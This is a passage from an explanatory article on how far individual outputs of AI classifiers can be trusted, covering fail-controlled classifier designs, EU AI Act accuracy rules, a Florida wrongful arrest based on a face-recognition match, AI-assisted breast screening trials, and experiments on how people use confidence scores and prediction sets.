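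Zhao and colleagues intended their model to supply the prior evidence that a calculation like the one for aircraft needs. In their 2025 revision, Bloomfield and Rushby still describe such evidence as hard to obtain for learned components. They suggest some modest sources, such as rerunning a loan application with a different race or gender and comparing the decisions. If the decision never changes, the lender has reason to expect little bias of that kind and can combine this evidence with ordinary tests. Together they may support a claim of one error in 1,000, but they fall far short of the 95% confidence in a faultless design that aircraft makers rely on.

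### Fail-controlled classifiers

If a developer cannot make errors rare enough, the system can at least withhold answers that look suspicious. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea from safety engineering to classifiers. A fail-controlled classifier either answers or refuses, and the system around it must have a safe response to a refusal. A car or train can stop, but an aircraft in flight needs a way to continue without the classifier's answer.

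The paper describes nine designs and tests seven of them. The two untested designs are a classifier with its own built-in checks and a timer that flags answers that take unusually long or short. The tested designs are:

- **Output check:** selective classification, as described earlier, with a confidence threshold of 0.8.
- **Input check:** uses a second model to block inputs that look unusual.
- **Safety wrapper:** withholds an answer if either check fails.
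- **Recovery blocks:** try several protected classifiers in turn until one gives an acceptable answer.
- **Voting:** gives an answer only if enough protected classifiers agree. A second version gives more weight to the more reliable ones.
- **Stacking:** trains another classifier on the answers and refusals of the others.

The researchers used three tabular datasets and three image datasets. They deliberately included unfamiliar inputs, such as kinds of network attack that were missing from the training data, or rotated and noisy photographs. The unfamiliar inputs made up 8% to 20% of each test set.

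The following results are for a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on the three tabular datasets. They show how many errors each check let through and how many correct answers it withheld per 1,000 cases.

| Dataset | Errors with no check | Output check | Input check | Safety wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 123 | 123 errors, 1 right answer lost | 26 errors, 124 lost | 25 errors, 125 lost |
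| Computer errors | 62 | 56 errors, 23 lost | 18 errors, 22 lost | 14 errors, 44 lost |
| Failures in a metro control system | 126 | 126 errors, 1 lost | 0 errors, 1 lost | 0 errors, 1 lost |

The output check caught almost no errors on two of the datasets because the random forest assigned high confidence to its mistakes. With logistic regression on the network attacks, the same threshold caught 93% of the errors but withheld 62% of all answers, most of them correct. The effect of a fixed threshold such as 0.8 therefore depends on the classifier.

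The input check did much better, especially on the metro data, where it caught nearly every error with almost no downside. But the checkers were ordinary supervised models, which normally need examples of the inputs they are meant to block, and a hospital cannot supply examples of problems it has not foreseen. The paper does not describe the examples its checkers learned from.

The image tests are more relevant here because they used deep networks. Averaged over three datasets of photographs, showing flowers, food and facial expressions, a DenseNet with an input check gave 787 right answers and 181 wrong ones per 1,000 images and withheld 32. With an output check instead, it gave 622 right answers and 51 wrong ones and withheld 327. The output check therefore resulted in 130 fewer wrong answers but also 165 fewer right ones. Of the answers the network still gave with the output check, 7.6%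 were wrong.

Results varied between the image datasets. On the facial expression dataset, safety wrappers around a VGG network caught almost 90% of its errors. On the flower dataset, about 60% to 70% of the answers that output checks and wrappers withheld were correct.

The figures for unfamiliar images are hard to reconcile with these averages. In a separate test, the DenseNet's input check reportedly blocked 83% to 99% of unfamiliar images. Those images made up 20% of the test sets, so the check should have blocked at least 17% of all images, but the reported average is 3%. The figures for tabular data do not have this problem.

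Khokhar and colleagues found that, among the combined designs, voting let the fewest errors through overall. Stacking sometimes corrected errors rather than only withholding them. On the metro data it was almost perfectly accurate, because the final classifier learned that a refusal usually meant a failure. This works only when there are two classes and one of them means "something is wrong". Stacking also withheld no predictions on unfamiliar inputs in the three tabular datasets, so it gave no warning when it misclassified one.

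The researchers chose the threshold of 0.8 after looking at their results, so those results may be somewhat optimistic. The networks were also old designs working on small images, and newer ones would probably make fewer errors. The comparison is therefore more useful for showing each design's tradeoff between errors and refusals than for predicting the error rate of a current medical system.

A protective design can lower the error rate, but it does not reduce the number of tests needed to prove a given rate. Showing that fewer than one case in a million leads to an accepted wrong answer still takes 3 million tests of the complete system. The developer must also show that refusals are rare enough to be manageable, but this takes far fewer tests because refusals are more common than accepted wrong answers.

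### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate but does not define how accurate. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, they must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The expected level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Recital 74*. The developer's instructions must state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, for example through backup or fail-safe plans, and be protected against adversarial examples where appropriate.

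Two other articles of the Act, as adopted in 2024, concern single outputs more directly. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which can help an investigator reconstruct a disputed case. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, disregard or override their outputs, and stop them. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera, two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement adds a check on each match but does not limit how often matches may be wrong.

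These rules do not apply yet. The date given earlier, 2 December 2027, applies to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, such as systems for robot-assisted surgery, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes.

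The standards matter because a system that conforms to them counts as complying with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on how companies manage quality, and were still working on the rest. Developers therefore have no official standard yet for what accuracy is "appropriate" for a cancer classifier.

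Aviation rules limit catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to about one in a billion hours. An engineer can use this limit to work out how often a component may fail, taking backups into account. Neither this limit nor the AI Act specifies how likely any one output must be to be right.

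## Do people decide better with confidence scores?

No rule sets a minimum probability of being right for a single output, so the police officer or doctor who receives it has to judge how much weight it deserves. A confidence score helps only if that person knows what it measures and has some way to catch wrong answers. Police in Florida had neither when they arrested innocent people after face matches. Breast screening programmes have come much closer to providing both.

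### The Jacksonville Beach arrest

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the case, and in June 2026 Dillon sued, represented by lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation.

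Accounts of the case differ on basic facts. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* gives the man's first name as Richard and the year of the arrest as 2023. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 13 July, he is Robert Dwayne Dillon, he was arrested on 26 August 2024, and prosecutors dropped all charges on 24 October, 59 days later (the complaint miscounts this as 69). The complaint presents one side of a lawsuit, so its claims about what officers knew are allegations, but it quotes police records for many of the main events.

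An officer had used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's security footage. In the photos, the man's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office used these photos for its face search. On 15 December 2023, a sergeant there emailed the investigator in Jacksonville Beach, whose notes record "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

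The investigator phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon denied any involvement, said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant's manager had already told police that the man they were looking for was a regular customer, which is unlikely to be true of Dillon, who lives 300 miles away. In January, a search of licence-plate cameras found no trace of Dillon's two vehicles in the county around the day of the incident. The search is much weaker evidence, since a driver can miss the cameras or take another car.

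But the manager also picked Dillon's photograph out of six and wrote that she was 100% sure. The investigator applied for a warrant based on the 93% match and the manager's identification. The ACLU alleges that he left out the phone call, the plate search, the poor quality of the pictures and the manager's remark about a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant, and Dillon spent a night in jail.

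On their attorney's advice, Jacksonville Beach police declined to comment on the lawsuit, according to Jacksonville Today's *Faulty facial recognition leads to lawsuit after Jacksonville Beach arrest* (2026). In a statement quoted in the complaint, the department said it submits all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office, which decides whether to proceed. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose office ran the search, said he would "probably kick you out of my office" if an officer offered him a face recognition hit as grounds for an arrest.

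The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs a face search system called FACES for police across Florida, said more bluntly that results are "never 'matches'" and that the officer was wrong to rely on one. The original June version of the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) identified FACES as the system used and named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant. The July version does neither, so it is unclear which program produced the 93%.

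### What a similarity score measures

A face recognition program converts each face into a feature vector, which police documents call a template. It then compares the unknown face's vector with those of photographs in a database. The similarity score measures how close two vectors are, on a scale the developer chooses. Some programs use percentages and others use numbers up to 1,000.

A percentage score from a face recognition system is not the probability that two photographs show the same person. Two people in the database could each score 93% against the same picture of a man, but at most one of them can be him, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. If he is not in the database, the correct probability for everyone on the list is zero, however high their scores.

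Police also blur the distinction between similarity and probability. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office told Action News Jax, a local television station, that the score is "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are". One of Dillon's lawyers calls the 93% figure "meaningless" in News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026). That is slightly overstated, because a higher score from the same program on equally good pictures is stronger evidence than a lower one. But nobody can tell how strong the evidence is without knowing how often the program gives the wrong person a score of 93%.

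Searching a larger photo database produces more false matches. Suppose police compare a picture with photographs of 10 million people, using a program with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, one in every 10,000 comparisons between different people scores above the threshold for a match. The search will produce about 1,000 wrong candidates. Even if the program also finds the culprit, only one of the roughly 1,001 candidates is the right person.

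A stricter threshold helps, but most candidates are correct only when the false match rate is extremely low. The last two columns give the share of correct candidates over many such searches, assuming the program always finds a culprit who is in the database.

| False match rate | Wrong candidates per search | Right, if the culprit is always in the database | Right, if he is there half the time |
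|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 91% | 83% |

The FACES database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, so the same false match rates would produce almost four times as many wrong candidates there. Poor pictures make errors more likely still. Photographs taken for driving licences and police records show a well-lit face looking at the camera, unlike most security footage. A false match rate measured on good photographs is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a phone picture of a screen.

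Programs usually list only the closest candidates, but the top candidate can still be the wrong person. According to the complaint, the sergeant did not tell the investigator how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored. If five others had scored 92%, the investigator would have had much less reason to rely on the 93% match.

A developer could calibrate similarity scores to turn them into probabilities, but this would require many past searches with known outcomes, made with similar pictures and the same database. Even then, the probabilities would not account for what police knew about Dillon, such as where he lived.

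### Why the lineup did not confirm the match

The ACLU argues that the manager's choice mostly repeated the computer's error, although it looked like independent evidence. Dillon had come up in the search because he resembled the man in the footage. Police normally choose the other faces in a lineup to resemble the suspect, which here would have meant resembling Dillon. Dillon, though innocent, was therefore likely to look more like the man in the restaurant than any of the other five did.

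Suppose a candidate has a 1 in 11 chance of being the culprit, or odds of 1 to 10, and a witness would certainly pick the real culprit from six photographs. An officer who believes the witness would pick an innocent man only one time in six multiplies the odds by 6, which raises the chance to 38%. If a second witness picks him too, the chance appears to rise to 78%. But if he looks so much like the culprit that both witnesses would pick him even if he were innocent, their choices add nothing and the chance is still 9%.

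Real witnesses fall somewhere in between, since someone with a good memory may notice that the look-alike is the wrong man. The manager had seen the customer several times, so her choice was some evidence, though more than two months had passed. Police never showed the photographs to the girl.

In another Jacksonville case, prosecutors dropped charges in 2026 against Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man whom police had linked to the sale of a stolen car. Action News Jax reported an 85% face match. The buyer and his brother had each spent about half an hour with the seller, and both wrongly picked Richardson from lineups. Timesheets later showed that he had been at work in North Carolina. By then he had spent more than 50 days in jail, and he said he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

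The sheriff's office objected to treating face recognition as the deciding factor. In a further statement in Action News Jax's *JSO*, it said that the software was one tool among many and that two judges had found enough evidence for the arrest. But several layers of human review failed to correct the false match. The witnesses saw Richardson's photograph only because the search had produced his name, and the judges relied partly on the witnesses.

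A third Jacksonville case became public in the autumn. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old man, identified only as Nick, whose wrongful arrest cost him $45,000. According to *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026), a deputy relied on face recognition instead of investigating fully and arrested Nick for soliciting a child online. Prosecutors did not add the deputy to their list of officers with doubtful credibility, because that list is generally for dishonesty, not mistakes.

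Nobody knows how common such arrests are. The ACLU counts 15 publicly known cases in the United States, while Dillon's lawyers count more than two dozen since 2019, according to News4JAX. Neither count is an error rate. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, most of which presumably lead to no arrest, and some wrongful arrests never become public.

A written warning did not prevent Dillon's arrest. The Jacksonville Beach department already had a policy that describes FACES results as "strictly investigative leads" and requires officers to make their own identification. But the policy does not explain what counts as independent evidence, so an officer could reasonably think that a lineup was enough. Detroit and Indiana forbid arrests based only on a face match followed by a lineup. That rule would have covered Dillon's case, and it addresses the mistake of treating such a lineup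 as independent evidence.

Having a second person check the faces, as European law will require for some uses, may help less than it seems, because that person also sees two faces that look alike. Even professional face examiners have made errors about 30% of the time in simulated searches, according to the complaint. Evidence unrelated to the face, such as a payment record from the restaurant or the location of Dillon's phone, would have been a better check.

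### Breast screening

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), and a group discusses the doubtful ones. Women with suspicious findings are recalled for further tests. A false alarm causes worry and perhaps a biopsy. Because a biopsy usually shows whether the woman has cancer, the programme also learns how often it raises false alarms.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German PRAIM study, which tested software in this setting. More than 460,000 women attended 12 screening sites, where 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. At least one radiologist used it in about 261,000 examinations.

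The software uses two thresholds. It labels examinations with very low scores "normal", but a radiologist still reads them. In PRAIM, more than half of all examinations received this label. If a radiologist judges an examination with a very high score to be clear, the software's "safety net" shows an alert, marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to look again.

The score had more influence in Sweden's MASAI trial. Researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary screening by two readers or to screening with software that rates each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations rated 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues published the detection results in 2025.

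| | PRAIM, with software | PRAIM, without | MASAI, with software | MASAI, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Readings by radiologists | two per woman | two per woman | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In both studies, radiologists with the software found more cancers while recalling about the same number of women. In MASAI, the number of readings also fell by 44%. MASAI is the stronger evidence because women were randomly assigned to the groups. In PRAIM, the radiologists chose when to use the software, and they may have used it more often on certain kinds of examination. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this, but no such adjustment is certain to be complete.

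Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so detecting more is not automatically a benefit. Interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next, are a better measure of what the readers missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported these in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in the main results of MASAI. There were 82 with the software (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 without it (1.76 per 1,000). The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the software was not clearly worse, and it did. Screening found 80.5% of all diagnosed cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

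The thresholds produced the saving in work in MASAI, because the score determined how many radiologists read each examination. The extra cancers detected are harder to attribute, because radiologists saw the score and the marked areas together, and the trial had no group of women whose examinations were read with only one of the two.

PRAIM provides a rough estimate of how many cancers the safety net helped detect. The safety net produced 3,959 alerts. Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, close to the difference of 1.0 between the two groups. But the second radiologist would have caught some of these cancers anyway, so the safety net's contribution was probably smaller.

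Radiologists rejected 73% of the alerts, so they did not simply obey the software. Whether they rejected too many is unclear because the study did not yet have data on interval cancers.

In both programmes, the score only had to rank examinations well enough to decide where people should look harder. It did not have to be a correct probability, and a person still read every examination. The Florida police needed much more from a 93% match. Individual patients were still at risk, though. About one in five of the cancers in MASAI's software group were found only after a screening had missed them.

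### Experiments with scores

The screening studies measured whole programmes, but controlled experiments can show more directly how people use a confidence score. In 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave 180 radiologists a classifier's probabilities for diseases on chest X-rays. On average, the probabilities did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses. The radiologists gave the classifier's information too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent even though both came from the same image.

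That is underreliance, but overreliance can be just as strong. Also in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. The suggestions came without confidence scores, so the experiment does not show whether low scores on the wrong suggestions would have helped.

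Training in the use of AI does not stop doctors from being misled by its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on AI, advice from a language model on written cases. The doctors were randomly assigned to two groups, and one group's advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases. That group scored 73%, compared with 85% for the group whose advice had no added errors. The doctors were free to ignore the advice and consult other sources.

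In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), Li, Yang and colleagues found that participants' confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI system displayed, and that the effect could persist after the system was gone. Telling participants immediately whether each decision was right reduced the effect. Doctors and police officers rarely get such quick feedback, so the effect may be stronger at work than in the experiment. This effect undermines the usual advice to trust the machine only when its confidence is higher than your own, because the two are no longer independent.

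Many people now see a written answer with no confidence score. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve the answers. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence made people's estimates more accurate. Confidence scores can therefore be useful, but only if the answer conveys them to the reader in some form.

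A well-calibrated score may still be hard to use. Suppose an AI system is right in 70% of the cases where it gives a score of 0.7. Among those cases, it is right 90% of the time when its user also feels sure, but only 50% of the time when the user feels unsure. The score hides this difference, which matters to the user. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz et al., 2025) tested this with 703 people who guessed the colour of cards with an AI system's help. Players did better when the system's confidence was better aligned with their own. Adjusting the scores by multicalibration across groups defined by the players' confidence improved both the alignment and the results. A card game has known odds and low stakes, so we don't yet know whether doctors would benefit as much.

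### Experiments with prediction sets

A prediction set lists possible classes, so its user does not have to interpret a percentage. Experiments on whether this helps have had mixed results. In 2024, Cresswell and colleagues found that people classified more accurately with conformal sets, which grow longer for difficult cases, than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage. In the same year, Zhang and colleagues found that people classifying easy images were no more accurate with conformal sets than when shown the network's top answer, and were sometimes less accurate. The sets had some advantage over simpler displays for images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were short.

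One reason may be that people are poor at deciding when to go outside the set. In an experiment with 2,751 participants, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2024) found that people did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could also choose other classes. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to a game about fighting wildfires, using an AI system to limit which moves players could make. Among the 1,600 participants, those with the system scored about 30% higher than those who played without help, and slightly higher than the AI system playing alone.

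Such a restriction works only while the lists usually contain the right answer. In the kidney disease study described earlier, three-quarters of one model's lists at the new hospital left it out. A doctor who had to choose from those lists could not have given most patients the right diagnosis, even if she knew it.
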